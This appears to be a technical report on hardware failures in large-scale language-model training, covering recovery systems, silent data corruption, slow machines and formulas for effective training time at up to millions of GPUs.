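| InfiniBand network error | 1 minute | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| CUDA error | 1.6 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
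| Operating system crash | 1.8 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Invalid numbers | 71 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Stress tests found no cause for some CUDA errors and invalid numbers because the fault was in the users' code. Wan and colleagues say their own times run from locating the fault to a successful restart. Ten seconds seems too short for that, since in separate tests their system took 46 to 65 seconds to restart a job even on the same machines. The shorter times probably cover only the decision to remove a machine. The times still differ greatly by type of fault, with invalid numbers taking more than 40 times as long to resolve as a CUDA error.

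### Standbys, checkpoints and the 97 percent result

ByteDance uses the daily failure rate of its machines to decide how many warm standbys to keep. It assumes that machines fail independently and keeps enough to cover 99 percent of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, that meant four standbys.

Wan and colleagues tested the standbys by simulating the removal of machines. On average, restarting with standbys was up to 11 times as fast as returning all the machines to the scheduler. The average included the loss of 32 machines to a failed network switch, which they assumed had a probability of 1 percent. In that case, the job would use the four standbys and wait for the scheduler to find and prepare 28 more machines.

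ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint at every step, so that a failure destroys very little work. Each server copies its part of the model into its own main memory and sends a second copy to a server outside its group, because ByteRobust may remove a whole group at once. The servers send these copies when the network would otherwise be idle, and training keeps more than 99 percent of its speed. Recovery then does not depend on remote storage, which is slower and can also fail. ByteDance recorded 1,104 errors in its storage system in three months.

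With these methods, effective training time reached 97 percent in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. The share dipped later in the run, when engineers introduced code for training on longer texts and the machines began to fail more often. Wan and colleagues also tracked a one-month job on the same cluster. This job trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The job's effective training time was lower, partly because its more heavily customized code required more restarts.

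They list 175 incidents for the three-month job. If the job lost 3 percent of 90 days, and these incidents caused all of the loss, then

0.03 × 90 days = 2.7 days = 3,888 minutes

3,888 / 175 = 22 minutes per incident.

This is about three to four times the average loss on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The true average is probably lower, because the list seems to omit failures that a simple retry resolved. ByteDance also had far fewer incidents, about two a day compared with Meta's nine, so both jobs could reach similar effective training times.

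### Restarting on the same hardware

Restarting alone resolved 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance and 73 percent at Alibaba, because many failures stop a program without breaking the machine it runs on. Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, uses this fact by keeping everything the job needs on the same GPU.

A small separate program holds the model in GPU memory, so the model survives when the training program crashes. A second copy of the training program waits alongside the first with its network connections already set up. After a crash, the second copy takes over and continues with the model still in memory, without loading a checkpoint.

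The retained model can still be damaged by a memory fault or by a crash during a weight update. If a memory fault makes part of the model unreadable, Leto reconstructs the lost part from extra data stored in the server's main memory. Leto also updates the weights in small pieces and keeps the old values of the current piece so that it can resume after a crash. These precautions lengthened a training step by 0.6 percent. In a test that interrupted updates and disabled memory at the same time, the model's error afterwards matched that of a run without faults.

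Kim and colleagues tested Leto on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs by killing one training process every 10 minutes. Recovery took 6 to 19 seconds, depending on the model. One model recovered in 19 seconds with Leto, compared with 88 seconds with a prepared spare machine. Their monitor detected each killed process in less than a second, so these times exclude the long wait that a hang can cause.

If the hardware is broken, Leto falls back on a spare machine and a checkpoint. In a test on the smaller cluster, half of the failures left the hardware usable. Recovery averaged 11 seconds for those and 57 seconds for the others. With these times, the benefit depends on how common reusable hardware is:

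at 22.7 percent: 0.227 × 11 + 0.773 × 57 = 47 seconds

at 73 percent: 0.73 × 11 + 0.27 × 57 = 23 seconds.

The comparison system, which always used a spare, averaged 59 seconds. Leto therefore saves only about a fifth of the recovery time at ByteDance's share, but more than half at Alibaba's. In a simulation of a 131,072-GPU cluster with a failure every 10 minutes, effective training time was over 95 percent, but every simulated failure left the hardware usable.

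TrainMover, by Lao and colleagues, speeds up the other case, in which a spare machine has to take over. A spare normally cannot finish preparing in advance because its role depends on which machine fails. But most machines in a job do nearly identical work, so TrainMover prepares the spare for at most three roles, in the first, middle and last parts of the model. The spare runs the slow first training step in advance and alone, using recorded data in place of messages from other machines. After a failure, the job replaces only the connections to the lost machine. Downtime was around 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, again excluding the time needed to find the fault.

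### Injected crashes on eight GPUs

Most developers test a recovery method only on the kind of training they designed it for. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight methods across different ways of dividing the work between GPUs. The tests used only eight GPUs of a 2017 design, each holding at most 2.7 gigabytes of model data. The results are weak evidence about recovery times on large clusters, but they show which designs stop when a process dies.

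Without any recovery method, six of the eight configurations halted after a single crash, including all the standard ways of splitting a large model. The surviving processes took 600 to 615 seconds to detect the crash because PyTorch's default timeout is 10 minutes. When Aljbab and Barrak set the timeout to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. They had first tried a different setting whose name suggests that it controls the timeout, but it had no effect. An engineer could easily make the same mistake and discover it only during a real failure.

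The two configurations that survived do not wait for every GPU at each step. In one, a server collects whatever results arrive within five seconds, and losing one of seven workers slowed training by about 14 percent. In the other, each GPU exchanges weights only with its neighbors. This second configuration processed 18 percent more data per second after the crash because it had one fewer GPU to wait for, but the model did not learn any faster.

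Aljbab and Barrak report on 133 workable combinations of configuration, recovery method and crash pattern, but they observed training continue or recover in only 10. In most of the others, a timer shut down the surviving processes before the recovery code could run. They calculated recovery times for the other combinations from data size and hardware speed. In separate checks, loading the data took 20 to 120 percent longer than calculated.

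Several crashes in quick succession were much harder to survive than one. When three processes died 30 seconds apart, every tested configuration halted except the one in which GPUs exchange weights with their neighbors. One method kept two extra copies of the model to survive a double failure, but the job froze before it could use the second copy. Better software could probably have recovered in some of these cases, but an intact copy of the model is not enough if the remaining machines cannot reconnect.

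### Spares, surviving replicas and reachable checkpoints

All of these methods work best when one machine fails at a time. Spares are the easiest resource to exhaust. ByteDance's four standbys for 1,024 machines would cover almost any day of independent failures, but not the loss of all the machines connected to a single failed switch. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba keeps 6 percent of its GPUs in reserve, which would be about 61 machines in a cluster of that size. To exhaust that reserve, a saboteur would have to disable that many machines before the operator could repair any of them.

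Meta's method needs at least one intact replica to copy from. Twelve faults in the same replica would do little more damage than one, but a fault in each of the 12 replicas within a few minutes would leave none intact. The job would then have to load a stored checkpoint, which it saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Restarting would take up to 10 minutes, and the job would have to repeat an average of 17 minutes of work. Even this attack would therefore delay the run by up to about 27 minutes on average, if the storage and enough spares were available.

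The replicas also rely on a shared service to agree on which of them are healthy. Meta's engineers simulated a job of this size on ordinary processors and found that an early version of the service took nine seconds to reach agreement. They cut this to 0.7 seconds. In the full-scale test they killed a replica but left the service running, so the test does not show what would happen to the job if the service failed.

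Checkpoints in memory are fast to access but easier to lose than copies in storage. If each ByteDance server kept its second copy on one partner, two random failures among 1,200 servers would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of hitting a pair. A saboteur who knew the pairs could disable both servers in one and force the job back to an older checkpoint. A power cut across the whole building would erase every copy in main memory, and recovery would then depend on the servers' own disks or on storage elsewhere.

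## Silent data corruption and slow machines

Surviving replicas and copies in memory let a job recover quickly, but only if the numbers in them are correct. Some hardware faults corrupt a job's calculations without stopping it, while others only slow it down. Developers record far fewer of these faults than crashes, but a single one can waste much more time because no error message shows which of several thousand machines is responsible.

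### How one wrong number reaches every replica

With silent data corruption, the training software uses a wrong result as if it were correct. Suppose 128 replicas compute the gradient for one weight, and 127 of them get 0.02 while a defective chip in the last one returns 1,000. The replicas average their results to 7.8, almost 400 times the correct value, and all 128 apply the same wrong update. Wan and colleagues point out that combining the gradients also hides where the error came from.

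Engineers can't use the other replicas to repair the damage because those replicas now hold the same wrong weights, and so does every checkpoint the job saves afterwards. They have to return to a checkpoint from before the first bad update, and they may not know when that update happened. If a chip has been corrupting results for 12 hours, all the training from those hours is suspect. By comparison, a crash loses 15 minutes of work on average if the job saves a checkpoint every half hour.

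The visible damage can be very small. During Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion once suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. They all belonged to a single expert, one of the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. Salpekar and colleagues found the faulty server by looking up which machine held those weights and running diagnostics on it.

### How often corruption occurs

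Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini*. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to such corruption, or one every nine days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic record, from software that checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. The table converts the GPU records to a common scale.

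| Record | What the developer counted | Number | GPU-hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Interruptions | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions | 37 | 1.5 million |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | Faulty servers | 7 | 8.1 million |
| ByteDance | Confirmed incidents | 18 | 1.9 million |
| ByteDance | Faulty GPUs | 13 | 2.7 million |

Ordinary interruptions in Meta's larger job occurred once every 83,000 GPU-hours, about 18 times as often as interruptions from corruption and invalid numbers. The seven faulty servers caused an average of five interruptions each, presumably because engineers needed several attempts to identify them.

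Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. A developer without ByteDance's checks would probably have missed most of the others, so Meta's counts may understate how often its chips produced errors.

Corruption also often appears later in a machine's life than many other faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, tracked confirmed cases at ByteDance. A quarter appeared in tests before deployment and another quarter in the first two months, but 40 percent appeared after about a year. They attribute the late cases to wear in the chips' circuits. A developer that reuses a cluster may therefore have fewer cable faults but more corruption, although these percentages describe only a few dozen GPUs.

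### What corruption does to a model

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured the effect of real faults using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with settings that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

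Some individual calculations were wrong by factors of more than 100, but the combined effect on a training step was small. When the researchers reset the weights after every step to stop errors from accumulating, the largest error was 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient. Without the resets, the weights on the faulty servers gradually drifted from those on the healthy ones, but the training loss, which measures the model's error, stayed almost identical.

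Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. Most of the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as those from healthy servers, and the two groups' answers differed no more than those of models trained on the same data in different orders. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model answered every question in one test incorrectly.

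Each model in these experiments trained entirely on one faulty server. In a job with 128 replicas, averaging would dilute a 5 percent error in one of them to well under 1 percent, but it protects much less against a single enormous value like those in Meta's job. The pretraining experiments were also too short, and their models perhaps too small, to show whether the drift eventually causes a jump in the loss.

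Later experiments support the finding that the loss is a poor warning signal. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults and found that the loss often looked normal, although the same kind of fault sometimes ruined training. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that a large initial error can fade and a smaller one can do lasting damage. Engineers who discover corruption therefore can't easily tell whether they need to discard any work.

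### The cost of finding the faulty machine

Salpekar and colleagues report that tracing each of the seven faulty servers took from several hours to multiple days. Engineers must have done some of the longer investigations while training continued, because the job ran for about 74 days and lost 3 to 5 percent of that time, or 53 to 89 hours, to failures of every kind. Even if corruption had caused the entire loss, that would be 8 to 13 hours per server. Meta's figure for lost time may also leave out work that engineers later discarded.

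Still, a ten-hour stop (an invented but plausible figure) would lose as much time as 75 to 120 ordinary interruptions in this job, at 5 to 8 minutes each. In ByteDance's case, the stress tests took more than eight hours, which is in the same range.

The search takes so long partly because corruption looks like a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe a job in which a wrong count gave a block of data the wrong size. The program crashed later, in a correct line of code, so the error message pointed engineers to the wrong place. In another case, they started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped at different steps in six of them, and the other four ran normally. A software bug would usually have appeared at the same point each time. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug before they suspected the hardware.

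Standard stress tests miss many of these machines. A defect may appear only in one type of calculation and for certain input values. Some of ByteDance's GPUs made an error as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Zheng and colleagues found that stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic software on eight faulty machines, and it identified two. All eight had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, so they were harder to detect than a typical defective machine.

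Conventional diagnosis reruns parts of the job until the fault reappears. Zheng and colleagues estimate how much computing this takes, and the table gives their estimate as a share of the computing for the entire training run.

| How often the error appears | Repeating lost training | Finding the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 1.5% | 29% |
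| 1 step in 10,000 | 1.5% | 290% |

These estimates are rough. The last two rows include the same amount of repeated training, although the number of corrupted checkpoints rises from at least one to at least ten. A developer would also stop searching long before it had used enough computing to train the model three times, and could instead remove a whole group of suspect machines, as ByteDance does with hangs. The estimates still show why a defect that rarely appears can waste more computing than one that appears at every step.

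### Repeating a calculation to expose a bad chip

A healthy GPU can give slightly different answers to the same problem because it rounds the result of every addition and often adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001.

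Deterministic training fixes the order of additions, the random numbers and the choice of algorithms, so two healthy machines with the same input produce exactly the same bits. Any difference points to a hardware fault or a software bug. Zheng and colleagues found that training this way at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent.

Their system begins a search by splitting the job's replicas in half and giving both halves the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the results that pass between parts of the model. If the halves disagree, a third set of healthy machines can show which one is wrong. The job drops the suspect group and resumes from a verified checkpoint within an hour. Engineers then repeat the faulty step on the suspect machines alone and compare every intermediate result until they find the first error, which takes less than an hour more.

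The system had identified 40 defective GPUs by mid-2026. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected every confirmed case, but confirmed cases exclude any defect that no method detected. When they deliberately introduced faults, the system caught 91 percent of them, after an average of three steps. Monitoring the loss caught only 16 percent, after an average of 127 steps. At 20 seconds per step, which is typical of Meta's largest jobs, 127 steps take 42 minutes. In that time, a job that saves every 100 steps would store at least one corrupted checkpoint.

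Google uses a similar method during training. On its earlier large runs, engineers could need many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It usually identified a chip with intermittent faults within a few minutes. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the run repeated about 0.25 percent of its steps, and that 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption:

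0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015, or about one step in 6,700.

Repeating 0.25 percent of steps takes less than four minutes a day and avoids a search of many hours. The estimate of one corrupted step in 6,700 is probably too low, because Google repeated only steps that looked suspicious, and Ma and colleagues found that corruption can leave the loss unchanged.

Lei and colleagues' software looks for errors even when training appears normal. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing. If C is the product of matrices A and B, and **1** is a column of ones, then

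C**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side gets the same sums with far less work than a second full multiplication. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the software saves the inputs and repeats the suspicious part when the GPU is idle. Training already computes some intermediate results twice to save memory, so the software also compares the two versions.

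These checks slowed jobs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 percent, which would add 12 hours to a 60-day run. Other methods later found one faulty GPU that the software missed. The fault appeared in a part of the model that the software did not check. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) also describes deterministic training on tens of thousands of processors, with checks during idle periods.

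If a check catches the error immediately, repairing it takes little time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that repeating the latest step was enough to limit the damage from harmful errors in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### One slow machine sets the pace

If a straggler takes 22 seconds for its share of a step and the other GPUs take 20, every step takes 22 seconds. Over a week, the job loses 15 hours of training, about as much as in 115 to 180 ordinary interruptions of Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

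Lao and colleagues cite two studies on how common the problem is. The first, Falcon, examined clusters at Alibaba. By their account, it found an average slowdown of 34.59 percent from background programs and network faults, and network slowdowns of 15 to 35 percent in 40 to 50 percent of large jobs. Lablup cites the same 34.59 percent as the average delay from stragglers of all kinds, which affected 59 percent of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs. If that average covers only the affected jobs, as Lablup's wording suggests, the average over all jobs of that size is about 20 percent.

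The second study, *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), examined 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. It used recorded timings to simulate how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had all run at the same speed. Stragglers slowed 42.5 percent of the jobs by at least 10 percent and wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours.

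Lao and colleagues cite the 42.5 percent figure in a discussion of interruptions, but Lin and colleagues found that faulty machines caused little of the slowdown. More often, developers had divided the work unevenly. In 39.3 percent of jobs, most of the delay came from the GPUs that held the last layers of the model, which also had to calculate the loss. Differences in text length also caused delays, because the work of relating a text's words to one another grows with the square of its length. For this part of the calculation, one text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as long as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Another common cause was that the software paused to clear unused memory.

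Individual machines accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7 percent of the slowed jobs, or about 22 of all 3,079 jobs. Those jobs took three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slowed job. ByteDance's health checks had probably already removed many bad machines, and the method would not attribute a problem to individual machines if it affected many servers at once. Even so, the 10.4 percent mostly measures inefficiency that developers can include in their schedules, so it is a poor estimate of time lost to faulty hardware.

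Falcon found that network communication caused most slowdowns, while Lin and colleagues found that it had little effect. They attribute the difference to ByteDance's ample network capacity and its use of a cluster reserved for training language models. Network slowdowns at one company are therefore weak evidence about slowdowns at another.

*Guard* explains that ordinary health checks often miss stragglers because they mainly test whether a machine works correctly. Meta's software finds stragglers by measuring how long each GPU spends in data exchanges. Healthy GPUs arrive early and wait, so the GPU that spends the least total time in exchanges is usually holding up the rest. The operators of Lablup's cluster did not measure the speed of individual steps and noticed slow servers only when they compared one training session with another.

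## Calculating lost time and projecting it to 100,000 GPUs

The detailed failure lists come from jobs with at most about 32,000 GPUs. Estimates for larger jobs require scaling up the rates from those lists with a few short formulas. The results depend heavily on the assumed failure rate and restart time.

### From a failure rate to MTTF

Suppose a job runs on N servers, and each server interrupts it r times a day on average. All the servers together cause N × r interruptions a day, so the mean time to failure in days is

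MTTF = 1 / (N × r).

Llama 3 trained on 2,048 servers (N) and had 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 server-days (r). That gives 7.8 interruptions a day, or a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 3.1 hours.

The formula assumes that servers fail independently and that job size doesn't affect how often a server fails. Kokolis and colleagues report that the formula matched their observations on RSC-1 for jobs with 4 to 512 servers. A job on 100,000 GPUs has about 24 times as many servers as the largest of those jobs.

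MTTF is only an average. If failures occur at random, the chance that a job runs for time T without a failure is e^(−T/MTTF). At Llama 3's rate, 37 percent of the gaps between failures last longer than 3.1 hours, and 2 percent last longer than 12 hours.

### The share of time left for training

The training time lost to failures also depends on the restart time u (counted from the fault), the checkpoint interval t, and the write time w (the pause for saving one checkpoint).

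Over an elapsed time W, the job has N × r × W failures. Each costs the restart plus, on average, half an interval of repeated work, or u + t/2. If R is the time spent on useful training, the job writes R/t checkpoints, which cost R × w/t. The elapsed time is the sum of all three parts:

W = R + R × w/t + W × N r (u + t/2).

Solving for R/W gives the approximation that Kokolis and colleagues use:

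effective training time = [1 − N r (u + t/2)] / [1 + w/t].

The numerator subtracts the losses from failures, and the denominator accounts for the time spent writing checkpoints. All times must be in the same unit. The full version also includes the time a job waits in a queue after each failure, which the short version sets to zero because a high-priority job hardly waits. Kokolis and colleagues count only start-up tasks in u, so applying the formula to a real job requires adding the time needed to detect the fault and find the faulty machine.

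The losses from writing and from repeated work add up to roughly w/t + N r t/2. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives the best interval:

−w/t² + N r/2 = 0, so t = √(2w / (N r)).

This result goes back to a 1974 paper by John Young. At the best interval, the job spends as much time writing checkpoints as repeating lost work. Restart time does not appear in the formula because a restart takes equally long however often the job saves. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since doubling it from the optimum raises the combined loss by only a quarter.

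### An example with 2,048 servers

At Llama 3's rate, N r is one failure per 185 minutes. With the write cost of 2.4 seconds (0.04 minutes) that Epoch AI calculated for this run, the best interval is

t = √(2 × 0.04 × 185) = 3.8 minutes.

If a restart takes 10 minutes, the effective training time is

[1 − (10 + 1.9) / 185] / [1 + 0.04 / 3.8] = 0.936 / 1.011 = 93 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other restart times and for a checkpoint write time of five minutes, which Kokolis and colleagues give as typical of their research clusters.

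| Restart time | Write cost | Best interval | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 3.8 minutes | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 3.8 minutes | 93% |
| 20 minutes | 2.4 seconds | 3.8 minutes | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 77% |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 69% |

Llama 3's effective training time of over 90 percent implies that restarts took less than about 15 minutes on average, if the estimate of the time spent writing checkpoints is right.

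Faster checkpoint writing can make up for unreliable hardware. For a job on 12,000 of RSC-1's GPUs, with five minutes each for writing a checkpoint and restarting, the formula gives 74 percent productive time. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that to reach 90 percent, Meta would have to cut either the write time to about 10 seconds or the failure rate from 6.5 to about 1 per 1,000 server-days. Slow checkpoint writing is a software problem that several developers have since solved.

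Kokolis and colleagues also compared the formula with real jobs. Runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs that lasted at least two days had an effective training time of around 90 percent, slightly above the prediction. The researchers had no reliable way to measure restart and write times, so they assumed five minutes for each in both the prediction and the observed figure. The comparison is therefore a limited test, mainly of the number of interruptions and the time jobs spent queuing.

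### When the approximation fails

The formula holds only if u + t/2 is much shorter than the MTTF. In simulations of jobs with up to about 8,000 GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues found it accurate to within about 5 percent. As failures become more frequent, some occur while the job is still restarting or repeating work, but the formula counts the full lost time for each one. Once u + t/2 exceeds the MTTF, it gives a negative training time.

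Epoch AI derives an exact expression for the repeated work. The average time a job needs to get from one checkpoint to the next is

MTTF × (e^(t/MTTF) − 1) + w.

If the checkpoint interval equals the MTTF and writing a checkpoint takes no time, the job needs an average of 1.72 intervals to complete one interval of work, so 58 percent of its time is useful. The approximation gives 50 percent. If the interval is twice the MTTF, the exact share is 31 percent and the approximation gives zero.

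A similar correction applies to restarts. If a failure during a restart forces the restart to begin again, the job is training at a given moment only if no failure occurred in the previous u minutes, where u is the restart time. The probability of this is e^(−u/MTTF). For a 10-minute restart and an MTTF of 185 minutes, it is 94.7 percent, almost the same as the 94.6 percent from simple subtraction. The difference becomes large only when failures are a few minutes apart.

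Other errors come from assuming that failures are independent of one another and of checkpoints. A faulty storage system may crash the job just as it tries to save, and Kokolis and colleagues point out that the job then loses nearly the whole interval instead of half of it. Very large jobs may also be unable to save as often as the formula recommends, because a checkpoint has to wait for the end of a training step, which takes about 20 seconds on Meta's largest jobs.

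### Which failure rate to use

The published rates differ by a factor of about six. The last column of the table shows how often failures would interrupt a job on 2,048 servers at each rate.

| Record | Calculation | Interruptions per 1,000 server-days | MTTF on 2,048 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 105 / (124 servers × 60 days) | about 14 | 50 minutes |
| BLOOM | 1 to 2 / (48 servers × 7 days) | 3–6 | 2–4 hours |
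| Meta, RSC-1 | reported | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Meta, RSC-2 | reported | 2.3 | 5.1 hours |
| Llama 3 | 419 / (2,048 servers × 54 days) | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | reported | 2.3 | 5.1 hours |

Each developer counted something different. Zhang and colleagues partly estimated the number of OPT-175B restarts, and the BLOOM figure covers only broken GPUs. The rates for the research clusters cover only failures attributed to infrastructure, while the Llama 3 figure includes every unexpected stop, including those caused by software bugs. Counting only the 78 percent that Meta attributes to hardware would lower the Llama 3 figure from 3.8 to 3.0.

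The condition of a particular cluster seems to matter at least as much as the generation of its chips. BLOOM used the same type of GPU as OPT-175B but had less than half the failure rate, and the rates for Meta's two research clusters differ by almost a factor of three. The trend in the table since OPT-175B therefore may not mean that hardware has become steadily more reliable.

### Testing the estimate of a failure every 18 minutes

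Salpekar and colleagues base their case for a new recovery method on a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With 10-minute restarts, that leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training.

Their test cluster had 12,288 servers. A failure every 18 minutes is 80 failures a day, which gives a rate of

80 / 12,288 × 1,000 = 6.5 per 1,000 server-days.

The same paper gives a rate of 2.3 for the 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, the larger cluster would have

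12,288 × 2.3 / 1,000 = 28 failures a day, or one every 51 minutes.

At the lower failure rate, with a failure every 51 minutes, conventional 10-minute restarts would leave 80 percent of the time for training. This figure is calculated from the published rates, and nobody has measured it on a real job. Salpekar and colleagues predict the same share for their new method at the higher failure rate. If that method cuts the stall to three minutes, as they expect, it would raise the share at the lower rate from 80 to about 93 percent.

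Subtracting 10 from 18 also assumes that failures are evenly spaced. If they occur at random, some happen during a restart, and the job loses less time in total. The last column of the table corrects for this with e^(−u/MTTF). None of these shares includes repeated work or checkpoint writing.

| Interruptions per 1,000 server-days | MTTF on 12,288 servers | Training time, evenly spaced failures | Training time, random failures |
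|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (RSC-1) | 18 minutes | 44% | 57% |
| 3.8 (Llama 3) | 31 minutes | 68% | 72% |
| 2.3 (32,000-GPU job) | 51 minutes | 80% | 82% |

The job could also lose a lot of time repeating work. If it saved a checkpoint only every 33 minutes, as Meta's new system does for its stored copies, and failed every 18 minutes, it would usually fail before the next checkpoint. A conventional job of this size would have to save every minute or two.

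Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why the rate would almost triple. They describe the 18 minutes as an estimate from their studies in one place and as production data in another, and they show no calculation. They may have used the rate from RSC-1, because 6.5 is exactly the average that Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, measured there, but the match could be a coincidence. If the figure comes from RSC-1, it describes an older A100 cluster that many teams shared.

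The larger cluster may also have been less reliable. It was probably newer than the one that ran the 32,000-GPU job, and it spanned four buildings, which requires extra switches and long cables. The extra causes would have to stop the job 52 times a day to raise the total from 28 to 80 failures a day.

Network link failures could fill the gap under a pessimistic assumption. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. That lifespan implies 55 failures a day, almost exactly the size of the gap. But links in Meta's clusters have been much more reliable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 42 interruptions from switches, cables and network cards, or one per 58 years of GPU operation. At that rate, the network would interrupt a 100,000-GPU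 job about five times a day.

The lower rate is therefore the better guide for a cluster that has run for some time, while 18 minutes is plausible for a new or troubled one. Depending on which rate applies, a model that needs 60 days of useful training would take 75 days if 80 percent of the time is useful, or 135 days if 44 percent is.

### The case for scaling to millions of GPUs

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs, even with millions of GPUs. It assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Llama 3, so a job on a million GPUs would fail every three minutes. It then asks at what size the job would fail as often as it can save a checkpoint. If saving to storage takes about 2.5 seconds, as it calculates for Llama 3, that happens at

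50,000 hours / 2.5 seconds = about 70 million GPUs.

The limit on cluster size rises if GPUs save checkpoints to one another's memory. Each GPU in the Llama 3 run had 4 gigabytes to save. Sending four copies over a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second takes 0.32 seconds, which puts the limit at about 560 million GPUs. Developers would also train larger models on larger clusters, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation for a model whose size grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. The limit then lies between 94 billion and 9 sextillion GPUs, depending on how fast the network's total capacity grows. These figures mean only that saving checkpoints will not be the obstacle to larger clusters.

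Epoch AI calculates that a 60-day job on 1,000 GPUs that keeps two copies of everything would lose both copies of some part once in 533 runs. It states that replacing a lost copy takes 10 seconds, but its formula gives that result if replacement takes 10 minutes. With 10 seconds, the formula gives once in about 32,000 runs. A third copy makes the loss far rarer in either case, as long as servers fail independently.

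Epoch AI also assumes that spare servers are ready to take over immediately. A million-GPU cluster would lose 20 servers an hour, so 480 spares, or about 0.4 percent of the cluster, would be enough if each replacement took a day. The calculation excludes fires, earthquakes and power cuts. Epoch AI notes that a job can survive these only if its checkpoints are stored elsewhere.

The argument's main weakness is that these limits leave out restart time, which Meta found to be far longer than saving time. The table applies Epoch AI's test and failure rate to the whole stall, including the restart.

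| Stall after each failure | Basis | GPUs at which a failure arrives that often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Full restart at 98,000 GPUs | 300,000 |
| 3 minutes | Meta's prediction for its new method | 1 million |
| 30 seconds | Roughly what Google reports for Gemini 2.5 | 6 million |
| 2.5 seconds | Writing a checkpoint only | 72 million |

With full restarts, the limit is therefore 300,000 GPUs, only about three times the size of Meta's test. Keeping checkpoint copies in memory would not raise it much, because connecting the machines and running the first step took about 400 seconds in Meta's test. Even if loading the checkpoint took no time, the limit would be 450,000 GPUs. The true limit with full restarts may be lower, because connecting takes longer as the job grows.

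The simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* supports the same conclusion, though it assumes a high failure rate of one per chip per year. A job that has to stop completely after every failure spends 72 percent of its time on useful training with 150,000 chips and 18 percent with 2.4 million. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a cluster would need about 14 million GPUs to fail as often as the 2.4 million simulated chips. At that size, still far below 70 million, such a job would already lose most of its time. In the simulation with 2.4 million chips, a job that can continue on fewer chips spends 40 percent of its time on useful training, and one split into eight independent groups spends 80 percent.

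Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds only for developers who don't restart the whole job after each failure. Google has avoided full restarts on a real training run, and Meta has tested a method for doing so on nearly 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI warns that significant engineering work remains.

### What rack-scale systems may change

All the rates above are for servers with eight or fewer chips. Nvidia's newer systems connect a whole rack so tightly that it works almost like one large server. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, nine switch trays, and shared liquid cooling.

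For such a system, a rate per server has to be converted to a rate per tray or per rack. If each GPU fails as often as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days become 1.15 per 1,000 tray-days or 21 per 1,000 rack-days. The conversion does not change the MTTF of a job with a given number of GPUs, but a single failure can now affect many more GPUs.

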